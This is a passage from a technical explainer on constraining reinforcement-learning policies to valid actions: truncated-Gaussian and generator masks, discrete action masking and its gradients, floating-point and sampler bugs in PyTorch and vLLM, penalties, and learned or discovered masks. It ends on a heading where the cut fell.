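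**The distributional mask** truncates the Gaussian to the valid set. In several dimensions Z usually has no closed form, so the program cannot sample with a single random number as before. It instead uses a random walk called hit-and-run. Each step picks a random direction from the current point in the set, finds where the line in that direction meets the set's edges, and samples the next point from the Gaussian truncated to the segment between them. Stolz and colleagues use N³ steps for each N-dimensional action, so an action that controls six motors needs 216 steps. Every point on the walk lies in the valid set, so stopping too early distorts the probabilities but cannot produce an invalid action.

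### A gap in the generator and ray masks

The generator mask is safe if β lies in the cube. But Stolz and colleagues assume a Gaussian policy, which can sample β outside any cube. By their formula, the executed action is also Gaussian, with mean Gμ + c and covariance GΣGᵀ, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of β. Its support is unbounded unless G is zero. In the diamond example, 8.9% of executed actions would fall outside the valid set if each coordinate of β had mean zero and standard deviation 0.5.

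A Gaussian policy can also leave the valid set under the ray mask. Stolz and colleagues prove that the mask maps the full action range exactly onto the valid set, but a Gaussian can sample outside that range. For example, the mask maps a sample of (1.4, 1.4) to (0.7, 0.7), which requires 1.4 times the available power.

Neither the main text nor the appendix describes a step that bounds the sample. The experiments used Stable-Baselines3, which clips actions before sending them to the environment, but this guarantees a valid action only if the clipping happens before the mapping. Suppose the policy samples the latent point (1.6, 1). If the program clips it to the cube first, it becomes (1, 1), which maps to the valid motor action (1, 0). If the program maps it first, the result is (1.3, 0.3), and clipping that to the motors' individual limits gives (1, 0.3), which is still outside the diamond.

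The paper treats its masks as part of the policy rather than the environment, so the second order is a real possibility. The follow-up by Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, calls the latent space "box-constrained" but does not explain what keeps a Gaussian sample in the box. A simple repair is to clip the latent sample before the mapping, or to draw it from a Beta, tanh-squashed or truncated distribution. With any of these three distributions, the gradient formula has to use the new distribution, because the published formula for the generator mask assumes a Gaussian. The distributional mask does not need this repair.

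### What the 2024 experiments found

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, using ten random seeds for each setting. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In the 2D and 3D Quadrotor tasks, the policy has to steady a simulated drone. For these three tasks, the valid set contained only actions that the researchers had calculated to be safe in the current state, and it averaged 70%, 28% and 25% of the full range, respectively. In the fourth task, Walker2D, the policy controls a walking robot with six motors, and the combined size of the motor commands, √(a₁² + … + a₆²), had to stay at or below 1. About 8% of the full range meets this limit, and an episode ended as soon as the robot exceeded it.

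The table gives the average return after training, with the training time for Walker2D in the last column. Replacement is a simpler method that swaps each invalid action for a valid one.

| Method | Seeker | 2D Quadrotor | 3D Quadrotor | Walker2D | Hours (Walker2D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 0.88 |
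| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 0.96 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 0.56 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run in full | about 60 |

The masks clearly beat plain PPO on all the tasks where they ran. They also beat replacement on Seeker and Walker2D, but the differences on the Quadrotor tasks are small. Scores vary a lot between runs. The ray mask's standard deviation on Walker2D was 993, about half its average score.

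Plain PPO did so badly on Walker2D mostly because its episodes kept ending early. When Stolz and colleagues removed the power limit, its return rose to 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions met the limit. The ray mask's return was about a tenth lower, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long as plain PPO on Walker2D, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of the comparison there. Its random walk is the main reason, because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of motors. The generator mask took about 15 times as long as plain PPO on Seeker, where most of that time was spent computing the valid set in each state. On Walker2D, where the set never changes, it took only 1.6 times as long.

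### Why the probabilities have to match

The distributional mask's learning rule also had a problem. The mask sampled from the truncated Gaussian, but the policy update used the log-probability from the untruncated one. The correct log-probability is log N(a; μ, σ²) − log Z, and Z changes whenever the network changes the mean or standard deviation. Stolz and colleagues could not differentiate their numerical estimate of Z, so they treated it as a constant.

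In the one-motor example, the mean μ is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the reward equals the executed action, raising μ raises the average action, and the true gradient is 0.41. If the update leaves out log Z, the estimate averages −0.35, so training would lower μ when it should raise it.

In the follow-up, Stolz and colleagues say that one reason the shortcut fails is that the direction can be wrong. But the missing term is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting the exact average reward for that state removes this error and, in the example, returns the estimate to 0.41. PPO implementations do subtract an estimate of the average, so this error can't fully explain why the shortcut fails in PPO.

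Z also matters in PPO, which limits each update by comparing an action's probability before and after the update. If an update moves the mean from 0.9 to 1, Z falls from 0.58 to 0.50, and a ratio that ignores Z is 14% too low for every action. The PPO runs in the follow-up allowed changes of only about 10% to 22% before the limit took effect, so a 14% error is significant.

The entropy bonus should also use the truncated distribution. In the example, truncation reduces the Gaussian's entropy from 0.73 to 0.11. On [−1, 1], the truncated entropy cannot exceed that of a uniform distribution, which is log 2, or about 0.69. The untruncated entropy has no such limit, so using it brings back the clipped Gaussian's incentive to keep widening.

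Stolz and colleagues' second reason is that truncation often selects actions with a very low probability under the original Gaussian, which can make the policy gradient small. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the mean's score, (a − μ)/σ², which grows in magnitude as an action gets further from the mean.

### Approximating with boxes

If the valid set is a box and the motors' Gaussians are independent, the follow-up computes Z and the entropy exactly, one motor at a time. For other convex sets, it approximates the set with a box, but only in these calculations. The sampler still uses the true set, so a poor approximation can slow learning but cannot produce an action outside the set.

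The outer approximation uses the smallest box around the set, and the inner one uses a large box within it. A combined version takes a weighted average of the two results. The outer box gets a weight of 1/2^d in d dimensions, because a convex set tends to fill less of its outer box as d grows.

For the diamond, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the true Z is 0.71. The outer box gives 0.91, the inner box 0.47 and the combination 0.58, the closest of the three. Stolz and colleagues also tested random sets with two to six dimensions, with 1,000 cases for each, and the combination had the lowest median error throughout. A union of several boxes could also approximate a set that is not convex or has separate pieces, though they did not test this in training.

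### Rejection first, then a random walk

The follow-up also changes the sampler. Rejection sampling draws from the ordinary Gaussian until a result falls inside the valid set, and the accepted actions follow the truncated distribution exactly. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is 1.7 in the example with a mean of 0.9. If one draw in a million is valid, it takes a million attempts on average, which is too slow for a robot that needs a command every few milliseconds.

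Stolz and colleagues therefore stop after 100 rejections and switch to hit-and-run. When 1% of the Gaussian's probability lies inside the set, 37% of actions require the switch. In their timing tests, the combination avoided the very long waits of pure rejection sampling and was typically faster than hit-and-run alone.

The walk requires a convex set. If the set consists of separate convex pieces, the program first picks a piece at random, weighted by its share of the probability, and then samples within it. For other shapes, Stolz and colleagues recommend limiting the number of rejected samples and then using a fallback action known to be valid. This distorts the distribution but keeps the action inside the set. A program that executed its last rejected sample instead would lose the guarantee that its action is in the set.

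SAC also needs to know how a sampled action would change if the network's parameters changed. For an ordinary Gaussian, the program writes the action as a = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and differentiates with ε held fixed. The follow-up extends this to hit-and-run by drawing ε from a truncated standard Gaussian. However, the truncation region depends on μ and σ, so ε is not independent of the parameters. In the one-motor example, holding ε fixed implies that the average action rises by 1 for each unit increase in μ, when the true figure is 0.41. This error, too, affects what the policy learns but not whether its actions are valid. The one-number sampling formula for boxes avoids the error because y is independent of the parameters.

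### Results on three benchmarks

Stolz and colleagues tested the new methods with PPO and SAC on a two-dimensional Seeker task, a three-dimensional version of it and a two-dimensional Quadrotor task, with ten training runs for each setting. They represented the valid sets as boxes and as polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat sides.

On the two-dimensional Seeker, both algorithms did best with polytopes and the outer approximation, and exact formulas on boxes also produced high returns. Policies that used the untruncated formulas struggled to learn the task and failed on the three-dimensional version. On the Quadrotor, exact formulas on boxes gave PPO its highest returns and were among the two best options for SAC, while the untruncated formulas on boxes failed with both algorithms. The one exception to the general pattern was PPO with polytopes on the Quadrotor, where the untruncated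 formulas did slightly better than any of the approximations.

The success of the outer approximation is odd, since it was the least accurate in tests with more than two dimensions. Stolz and colleagues suspect that very small valid sets make the estimate of Z numerically unstable, and that the outer box helps because it overestimates Z. They leave this for future work.

The results for boxes are the best evidence that the formulas matter, because the sets and the sampler stayed the same and only the calculation of log-probability and entropy changed. They are harder to reconcile with the 2024 experiments, in which the distributional mask used the untruncated log-probability and still performed about as well as the other masks. The entropy bonus may explain the difference. In 2024 the researchers tuned the settings separately for each mask, which gave the bonus a weight of about 0.000003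 for the distributional mask on Seeker. In the follow-up they tuned PPO without truncation and reused those settings, which gave a weight of 0.0013 on the two-dimensional Seeker, about 400 times as large. A faulty entropy formula would do much more damage at that weight, although the tasks and software also differed.

The follow-up compares versions of truncation only with one another, so it does not show whether truncation now outperforms the ray mask or the generator mask. Truncation's advantage for containment is that its guarantee depends only on the sampler, so it holds even if the learning formulas contain errors.

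## Masking invalid discrete actions

When the actions form a list, as they do for the can robot, a program can set the probability of every invalid action to zero before it samples. This technique is called masking, and it is the discrete counterpart of truncation. The mask is a list with a 1 for each action that is valid in the current state and a 0 for each one that isn't. It usually comes from the rules of a game or from the simulator. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write the masked softmax as

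π′(a|s) = exp(z_a) · ν(s, a) / Σ_j exp(z_j) · ν(s, j)

where z_a is the network's score for action a and ν(s, a) is the mask's entry for it. An invalid action gets a zero in the numerator and adds nothing to the denominator, so the valid actions' probabilities still add up to 1. For the can robot at high charge, the chance of recharging falls from one in a million to zero.

### A four-action example

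*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses a toy problem with one decision and four actions, each of which earns a reward of 1. The network gives every action a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. If action a₂ is invalid, the program replaces its score with −10⁸ before the softmax, and the other three actions each get a probability of one third.

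Rejection sampling would give the same probabilities as masking, but it can be slow. In μRTS, the small strategy game that Huang and Ontañón use for their experiments, an agent on a 24 × 24 map must select the square of the unit it will command. Usually only 2 of the 576 squares are valid choices, so an untrained agent would need 288 attempts on average.

The mask also changes the learning update. For a softmax, the gradient of log π(a|s) is 1 − π(a|s) for the sampled action's score and minus the action's own probability for every other score. If the agent samples a₀ and earns its reward of 1, the results are:

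| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ (invalid) | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The masked update does not change the score of a₂. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which studies how to assign jobs to factory machines, points out that an invalid action can end up with a higher raw score than a valid one, because updates lower the scores of valid actions that turn out badly but not those of invalid actions. Only the mask then keeps the policy from choosing the invalid action.

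### Why the masked gradient is correct

The policy gradient formula still applies to a masked policy. Huang and Ontañón prove this by treating the mask as one more layer of the policy. In any given state, this layer either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax that follows. The masked policy π′ is therefore differentiable, and the gradient of log π′ gives its true policy gradient.

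The example confirms this. Every action earns a reward of 1, so changing the scores doesn't change the expected reward, and the true gradient is zero. The agent samples each valid action a third of the time, so the score of a₀ moves by 0.67 on a third of the draws and by −0.33 on the rest, which also averages to zero. If only a₀ earned a reward, the expected reward would be π′(a₀), whose slope with respect to a₀'s score is ⅓ × ⅔, or 0.22. The estimator would also average 0.22, because the agent samples a₀ a third of the time and each such draw contributes 0.67.

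The proof assumes that the mask depends on the state but not on the parameters being trained, so it doesn't cover a mask that the policy network computes. It also doesn't explain why training without a mask often goes badly, a question that Zabounidis and colleagues try to answer.

### Naive masking

Some programs sample actions with the mask but compute the update from the unmasked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón call this naive invalid action masking. The executed actions are still valid, but the gradient is computed for a different policy from the one that selected them.

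In the example, the naive update lowers the score of a₂ by 0.25 whichever valid action the agent samples, and raises the score of each valid action by 0.083 on average, although the true gradient is zero. In a one-step problem like this, the error for each action is the average reward multiplied by π′ − π, its masked probability minus its unmasked probability.

This error is harmless here because the three valid scores rise equally, but it changes the policy when the scores are unequal. Suppose the unmasked probabilities are 0.40, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, and a₂ is again invalid. Naive masking raises the valid scores by 0.13, 0.07 and 0.05 on average, so the most likely action increases its lead even though all three valid actions earn the same reward. Subtracting the exact average reward first would remove the error, as it would for the first distributional mask of Stolz and colleagues, which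 made the same mistake with a truncated Gaussian.

Naive masking also distorts PPO's limit on how far an update can change the policy. If training lowers the score of the invalid action a₂ from 1 to 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the masked policy stays the same, but the unmasked probability of each valid action rises from 0.25 to 0.30. PPO treats this as a 19% change, just under the 20% limit in Huang and Ontañón's settings. This distortion may partly explain why they measured far larger changes between updates with naive masking than with any other method.

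Naive masking did about as well as correct masking in simple resource-gathering tasks. But *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) reports that correct masking was clearly better in the full game.

The mistake is easy to make when one program generates the actions and another does the learning. For example, vLLM is widely used software for running language models, and one version of its sampler calculates the reported log-probabilities from the raw scores, before applying the list of allowed tokens. A training program that used those log-probabilities directly would be doing naive masking.

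### Actions with several parts

An action in μRTS consists of a unit, a type of action and details such as a direction or a target. A 24 × 24 map allows about three billion combinations. Huang and Ontañón's network therefore scores the options for each part separately, which takes 1,188 scores in total. The program then samples each part from its own softmax.

Separate masks for each part of an action have the same weakness as the boxes in the previous section, because they can't express a limit that links one part to another. Suppose the base can only produce units and the worker can only move. Masks that allow both units and both action types also allow "base, move".

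In one of their designs, Huang and colleagues solve this by sampling in order. The program first picks a unit, then queries the game for the action types and details that are valid for that unit, so the second mask can be specific to it.

Some systems mask only part of the action. For simplicity, the 2020 experiments masked only the choice of unit and the attack target, so the agent could still sample invalid actions. Huang and colleagues note that PySC2, a research interface to the game StarCraft II, masks the type of action but not its details. Masking therefore rules out invalid actions only if it covers every part of the action.

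### Is the zero exact?

Multiplying by ν gives an exact zero, but many programs use a large negative score instead. Huang and Ontañón use −10⁸, while *Optimizing Navigation And Chemical Application in Precision Agriculture With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives −10¹⁰ as an example. In exact arithmetic, −10⁸ still leaves the invalid action with a probability of about 10 to the power of minus 43 million. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the probability "not exactly but only virtually zero". On a computer it is usually exactly zero, because 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ and rounds them to zero.

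This rounding is much more reliable with a mask constant than with a score that training has pushed down. The program sets the masked score to −10⁸ at every step, which is about a million times further below zero than necessary.

Constants closer to zero are less safe. With −10, action a₂ would still have about a 6 in a million chance of being chosen. Later steps can also weaken the mask. For example, many samplers divide the scores by a number called the temperature to make choices more or less random. A constant of −100 is low enough by itself, but dividing the scores by a temperature of 10 raises the chance of a₂ to about 14 in a million.

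A constant can also be too large for the number format. The largest finite number in 16-bit half precision is 65,504, so −10⁸ doesn't fit.

Minus infinity avoids these problems because its exponential is exactly zero at any temperature, but it can break the entropy bonus. Entropy is a sum of terms of the form p log p, and for a masked action this becomes zero times minus infinity. Computers evaluate that as NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to everything calculated from it, including the network's parameters. With −10⁸ the term is zero. A program that uses minus infinity has to leave masked actions out of the sum.

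Multiplying probabilities by a mask can't remove a NaN, because zero times NaN is NaN. In *Device-side assert triggered after mask softmax output*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user training a StarCraft agent multiplied its probabilities by a mask of zeros and ones. After about 160,000 steps, all the masked probabilities were NaN.

### When no valid action is left

A faulty mask can rule out every action in a state. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and what the program does depends on how it applies the mask.

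If all four actions are invalid and the program replaces every score with −10⁸, the softmax gives each action a probability of 0.25. The program then picks an invalid action at random and continues without an error message. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant that adds the constant to the score instead of replacing it. If a program adds −1,000 to every score, the differences between the scores stay the same, and the policy acts as though it had no mask.

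If every action is masked with minus infinity, every probability becomes NaN. According to PyTorch's documentation, the sampler's input must be non-negative and finite, with a sum above zero, so a program that checks its input will stop with an error. For most systems an error is better than a random invalid action, although a robot in motion also needs a fallback. Some software leaves the check to the user. FlashInfer, a library of sampling and other routines for language models, can report which rows of its input had a valid distribution, but this option is off by default.

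A related problem arises when a program draws several different actions at once and too few are valid. PyTorch's *update doc for multinomial* removed a documentation example in which the sampler made four draws from four items weighted 0, 10, 3 and 0. It returned items 1, 2, 0 and 0 (counting from 0), so half the results had a weight of zero. PyTorch's *Multinomial raise error* records that the developers had decided to raise an error in such cases. But in *Bug with torch.multinomial*, a user of version 1.8.1 drew three items from four weighted 1, 0, 0 and 1 and got no error.

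### A sampler that returned masked items

Even when a mask sets probabilities to exactly zero, the sampler can return a masked action. In *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, the forum thread from the first section, a user's program repeatedly chose from 50 items and masked the ones it had already taken with minus infinity. The sampler occasionally returned a masked item, and the user reported a relative frequency of 0.00043 in a test of 100,000 runs. Each run made 6,400 draws, so if the figure is a rate per run, the sampler failed about seven times per 100 million draws.

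The first person to reply couldn't reproduce the fault, but another user did on two machines with graphics processors. The test confirmed that the masked probabilities were exactly zero before sampling. The fault appeared when the scores ranged from −10 to 10, but not when they ranged over ±1 or ±100, so testing only those other ranges would have missed it.

The sampler drew a random number between 0 and 1 and picked the first item whose running total of probabilities was at least that number. For probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, the running totals are 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, so a draw of 0.45 selects the second item. The third item is never picked, because its total is the same as the second item's and the second item comes first.

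A graphics processor, however, adds many numbers in parallel, and the rounding depends on how it groups them. Two totals that should be equal can then differ in the last digit, and a later total can even be smaller than an earlier one. In the description of fix 16075, for issue 13867 in PyTorch's *multinomial*, the developers explain that they could no longer reliably identify zero-probability items from the totals. The corrected code checks the original probabilities instead. A later PyTorch change, *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior*, replaced 16-bit totals with 32-bit ones, but according to its description, even 32-bit totals can decrease.

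An agent usually needs only one action per step, and PyTorch now has a different method for single draws, which a reply in *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator* explains. The program divides each probability by a random number from an exponential distribution and picks the item with the largest result. This selects each item with the right probability and needs no running totals. A masked item has a probability of zero, so as long as its random number isn't also zero, its result is zero and any valid item's result is larger.

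PyTorch seems to have adopted this method for speed. PyTorch's *torch.multinomial : fast-path for replacement=False* introduced it for draws without replacement and cut the time for one benchmark from 3.8 to 0.07 seconds. PyTorch's *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial* later extended it to all single draws on ordinary processors and Apple's graphics chips. PyTorch already used it on Nvidia's chips.

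Repeated draws from the same distribution can still differ slightly when the random seed is the same. In *Torch.multinomial with generator is not determinstic under certain conditions*, a user of PyTorch 2.5.1 drew 1,000 items from a million and repeated the test 1,000 times with the same seed. Eleven of the 1,000 draws varied between repetitions, each time between two neighbouring items. None of the items was masked, and the check from fix 16075 should catch any draw of an item with zero probability.

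### Faults in 2025 and 2026

More recent faults have affected the mask itself. zhougit86 (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix native Triton top-k/top-p kernel assumes contiguous logits*, repaired the part of vLLM that restricts each choice to the most likely tokens. The scores are in a table, and some models pad each row with unused columns. If each row has eight columns, six of them in use, then row 2 begins at position 16, counting from 0, but the faulty code read it from position 12 and so based the mask on the wrong scores. According to a bug report for PrimeRL, a program for reinforcement learning with language models, this could mask every token in a row and produce NaN.

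Masking can also fail if the softmax starts before the masking has finished. bkryu (2025), in *test: Fix test_sampling.py on Spark*, investigated this problem in a FlashInfer test that masks random tokens with minus infinity and then runs the softmax. On Nvidia's Spark computer, 3 of 324 test cases failed with rows of NaN. The two steps also overlapped on the faster B200 chip, but the test passed there, probably because the masking finished too quickly for the error to appear. The fault was in the test's set-up, and the fix makes the test wait for the masking to finish. In principle, the same overlap could leave an invalid action with its original score, which would be harder to notice than a NaN.

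A simple safeguard is to check the sampled action against the original mask before executing it. This takes very little computation and catches both sampler errors and a mask that the program applied too late, but it can't catch a mask that was wrong from the start.

### Exploration outside the policy

Some agents also choose actions without using the masked distribution. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks an action at random. If ε is 0.1 and one of four actions is invalid, an agent that doesn't mask its random picks will choose the invalid action on 2.5% of steps. Over 100 steps, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once. The agent must therefore pick at random from only the valid actions.

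The greedy choice also needs a mask, but setting an invalid action's value to zero can fail. If the valid actions have estimated values of −5 and −3, the agent will choose an invalid action with a value of 0. Setting the value to minus infinity prevents this as long as at least one valid action remains. Q-learning, which often uses epsilon-greedy exploration, also uses the highest value in the next state to update its estimates. Without a mask at that step, the estimates can include rewards from actions the agent will never be allowed to take, even if every action it executes is valid.

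## Policies whose mask is missing, learned or wrong

A mask prevents a policy from choosing invalid actions only if the program has a correct mask at every step. A robot that works from camera images has no list of valid actions, and in some engineering problems checking a single action takes a long simulation. Developers can instead penalise invalid actions during training, train with a mask and then run without it, or train a network to predict the mask. Under all three methods, the policy can still choose invalid actions, though how often it does so varies greatly.

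### Penalties compared with masks

Huang and Ontañón compared several of these options in their 2020 experiments with μRTS. The agent had up to 200 steps to gather resources. It earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. The researchers trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four random seeds for each setting. The table shows the average return after training.

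| Method | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no mask | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Masking | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Naive masking | 59.61 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |
| Mask removed after training | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

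On the largest map, penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 stopped the agents from selecting invalid units, which agents with neither a penalty nor a mask did on about 198 of the 200 steps. But the penalised agents gathered almost nothing. An agent can avoid every penalty by selecting its own unit and ordering it to do nothing, and it may settle for this before it finds a reward. The masked agents found their first reward after about 350 steps of training, while the penalised ones needed at least 7,000.

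When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents on the largest map selected an invalid unit about 150 times per episode, or on roughly three quarters of the steps. This is still far better than chance. Training with a mask raises the scores of the units that the agent uses, so it often selects them even without the mask.

The masked agents achieved a return of 40, but they could still take invalid actions because their mask was only partial. For example, an agent could order a worker to harvest an empty square. In the later experiments with the full game, Huang and colleagues tested a different partial mask, which covered the type of action but not its details. It had little effect, whereas a full mask considerably improved performance. The 2020 partial mask probably worked so well because it covered the unit and the attack target, which have far more options than the six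 action types.

### How large should a penalty be?

*VAM* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, describes a finite penalty as a soft constraint, because the best policy gives invalid actions zero probability only as the penalty grows without limit. This is true with an entropy bonus, which makes even the best policy take some invalid actions under any finite penalty. If only reward counts, any penalty that makes invalid actions worse than the best valid action is enough, though a softmax policy can only approach that optimum.

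Suppose a state has one valid action with a reward of 0 and one invalid action with a penalty of P, and the entropy bonus has a weight β. The best policy then chooses the invalid action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(P/β))

Huang and Ontañón used a β of 0.01. At that value, the invalid action has a 27% chance of being chosen with a penalty of 0.01, about 45 in a million with a penalty of 0.1, and about 4 in 10^44 with a penalty of 1. A large penalty is therefore better for containment. But in the μRTS experiments, the penalty of 1 gave the lowest or joint lowest return on every map.

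Without a penalty, an agent may have trouble learning that an action is invalid. If the action does nothing, the agent loses only one step. Most algorithms multiply future rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so with a typical γ of 0.99, a wasted step reduces the agent's expected future reward by only 1%. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, apply a known worst-case bound to the number of attempts an agent needs to detect such a small difference. The bound contains the factor (1 − γ)^−5, which is ten billion when γ is 0.99. They also object that penalties are hard to tune and waste data, because the agent has to try invalid actions to learn from them.

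### How training suppresses valid actions

Zabounidis and colleagues found another reason training without a mask goes badly. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, "descend" works only if the agent is standing on a ladder down and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Early in training, the agent is almost always in states where "descend" does nothing, so each update lowers the action's score. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, the score also falls in the ladder states the agent hasn't reached. When the agent does reach a ladder, it rarely tries to descend.

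They prove this for softmax policies whose scores are a linear function of a state's features, written φ(s). In a neural network, these features correspond to the activations just before the output. The proof needs two conditions:

- In every state the agent visits, the action is invalid and has a lower expected return than the best valid action.
- The features of the unvisited state s*, where the action is valid, overlap with those of the visited states. Formally, φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0, where E is the average over visited states and c(s) is the action's probability multiplied by how much worse it is than the policy's average.

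Each update then lowers the action's score in s* by the learning rate times this product. If these reductions add up to K and there are n actions, the action's probability in s* is at most

e^(−K) / n

The formula follows from the softmax. The scores start out equal, so each action starts with a probability of 1/n. The action's score has fallen by K, which puts e^(−K) in the numerator. The changes to all n scores add up to zero and the exponential function is convex, so the denominator is at least n.

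Craftax has 43 actions, so "descend" starts with a probability of 2.3%. This probability is at most 0.86% when K reaches 1, and below 0.01% when K reaches 5.5. An agent on the ladder would then need over 10,000 attempts on average to choose "descend", compared with 43 at the start. In the experiments, the probability fell below 0.01% within 50 million steps. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a game about getting through five rooms, the probability of "open door" next to a closed door fell from 9% to below 0.1%. With a mask, both actions kept probabilities of roughly 50% to 100% in the states where they were valid.

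Zabounidis and colleagues' bound is exponential in K, although they describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps. K need not grow in proportion to the number of steps, because each reduction in the action's probability gets smaller as the action becomes rarer in the visited states. If all states had the same features, the probability would eventually fall only in proportion to one over the number of updates. Even this slower suppression can delay training for a long time.

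An entropy bonus prevents the probability from reaching zero. The guaranteed minimum is exp(−r/(β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest possible reward per step. But with r = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this minimum is e^(−10,000), which is too small to offer any practical protection.

The agents eventually recovered. The probability of "descend" stayed below 1% for over 100 million of the billion training steps, and rose once the agents had visited ladders often enough. With the best of the three network designs, the final return was 43.9 without a mask, only 4% lower than the 45.6 with one. So in Craftax, suppression explains slow learning better than it explains poor final results. Early in training, the unmasked agents chose valid actions on fewer than 15% of steps, which is about what random choice would achieve, since 12% to 19% of the actions are valid in a typical state.

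### Predicting the mask

Training with a mask avoids suppression but leaves the agent dependent on the mask. On Craftax, the agent that scored 45.6 with its mask scored −0.9 without it, the score for losing nine health points and achieving nothing. The μRTS agents did better without their masks, keeping 43% of their return on the largest map.

Zabounidis and colleagues' remedy is feasibility classification, which adds an output to the policy network for each action to estimate the probability that the action is valid. During training, the simulator's true mask restricts the agent's choices and provides the correct answers for the classifier. After training, the program can build its own mask by allowing each action whose estimate is above 0.5. Training gives more weight to errors that would change the policy a lot. This weighting matters because a standard method that ignores the policy scored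 only 21.2 with predicted masks.

The agent with the weighted classifier scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted ones, a drop of about 11%. The paper's introduction reports a 2% drop, but that figure compares 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by the agent trained without a mask. By return alone, using predicted masks was therefore no better than training without a mask. Results were similar on Craftax-Classic, a smaller version with 17 actions, where the agent scored 18.4 with predicted masks and the one trained without a mask scored 19.2. On Corridor-5, both kinds of agent reached about 1.0, the maximum.

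The classifier was right about 99% of the time, but each mask combines 43 predictions. If each prediction had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 35% of the masks would contain at least one error. High accuracy can also hide a complete failure on a rare action. If "descend" is valid on one step in a thousand, a classifier that always forbids it traps the agent on the first floor but is still right about that action 99.9% of the time.

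### Discovering an unknown mask

The classifier needs a simulator with the true mask. Without one, the agent has to learn which actions are valid by trying them. Reboul and colleagues study how much the agent loses by learning this way. In their model, each state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, φ(s, a). The action is valid if the score φ(s, a) · u is positive, where u is a hidden list of d numbers. Each attempt reveals the exact score, and an invalid attempt sends the agent to the cemetery state for the rest of the episode.

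Suppose d is 2 and the agent tries an action described by (1, 0). The action scores −0.3, so it is invalid. The agent can now calculate that an action described by (2, 0) would score −0.6 and also be invalid. It then tries (0, 1), which scores 0.5. From these two results it can calculate that (1, 1) scores 0.2 and is valid. Every attempt whose outcome the agent could not predict reveals a new direction of u, so an agent that never takes an action it could have predicted to be invalid makes at most d invalid attempts, even with millions of actions.

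Some invalid attempts are unavoidable in the worst case. Reboul and colleagues describe a starting state with d − 1 actions, of which only one is valid, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. They are like identical doors. Each wrong choice costs the whole episode's reward, which is H for an episode of H steps. They prove that over T episodes, any learner's expected loss in the worst case is at least

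(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

With 100 doors, 10 steps per episode and at least 100 episodes, the bound is 250. An agent that tries the doors in random order opens 49.5 wrong doors on average and loses 10 each time, for an average total loss of 495. A real problem may be easier if some actions are known to be valid from the start.

In this model, one failed attempt proves that an action is invalid in that state. A penalty mixes this certain fact with uncertain rewards, so the agent lowers the invalid action's score only a little and later tries it again.

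A learner can also choose when to experiment. In a second example, some of the doors lead to a corridor that gives a reward of 1 per step, and at the far end the agent can test the same set of doors. A wrong choice there loses almost no reward because the episode is nearly over. An optimistic learner, which assumes that any untested door might be the best one, never uses the corridor because its total reward is slightly below the maximum. Reboul and colleagues' planning algorithm accounts for the reward lost in gaining information, and takes the corridor when that loses less. But a wrong door at the end of the corridor is still an invalid action, so the algorithm doesn't help if the harm comes from the invalid attempt itself rather than the lost reward.

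Knowing an old mask can reduce the number of experiments needed when the rules change. In tests on 1,000 random problems, both learners lost much less reward if they knew the new mask was close to an old one, though the benefit shrank as the possible distance between the masks grew. All these results assume that each attempt reveals an exact score. Many environments reveal only whether the action was valid, which rules out fewer possibilities.

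### What each kind of error costs

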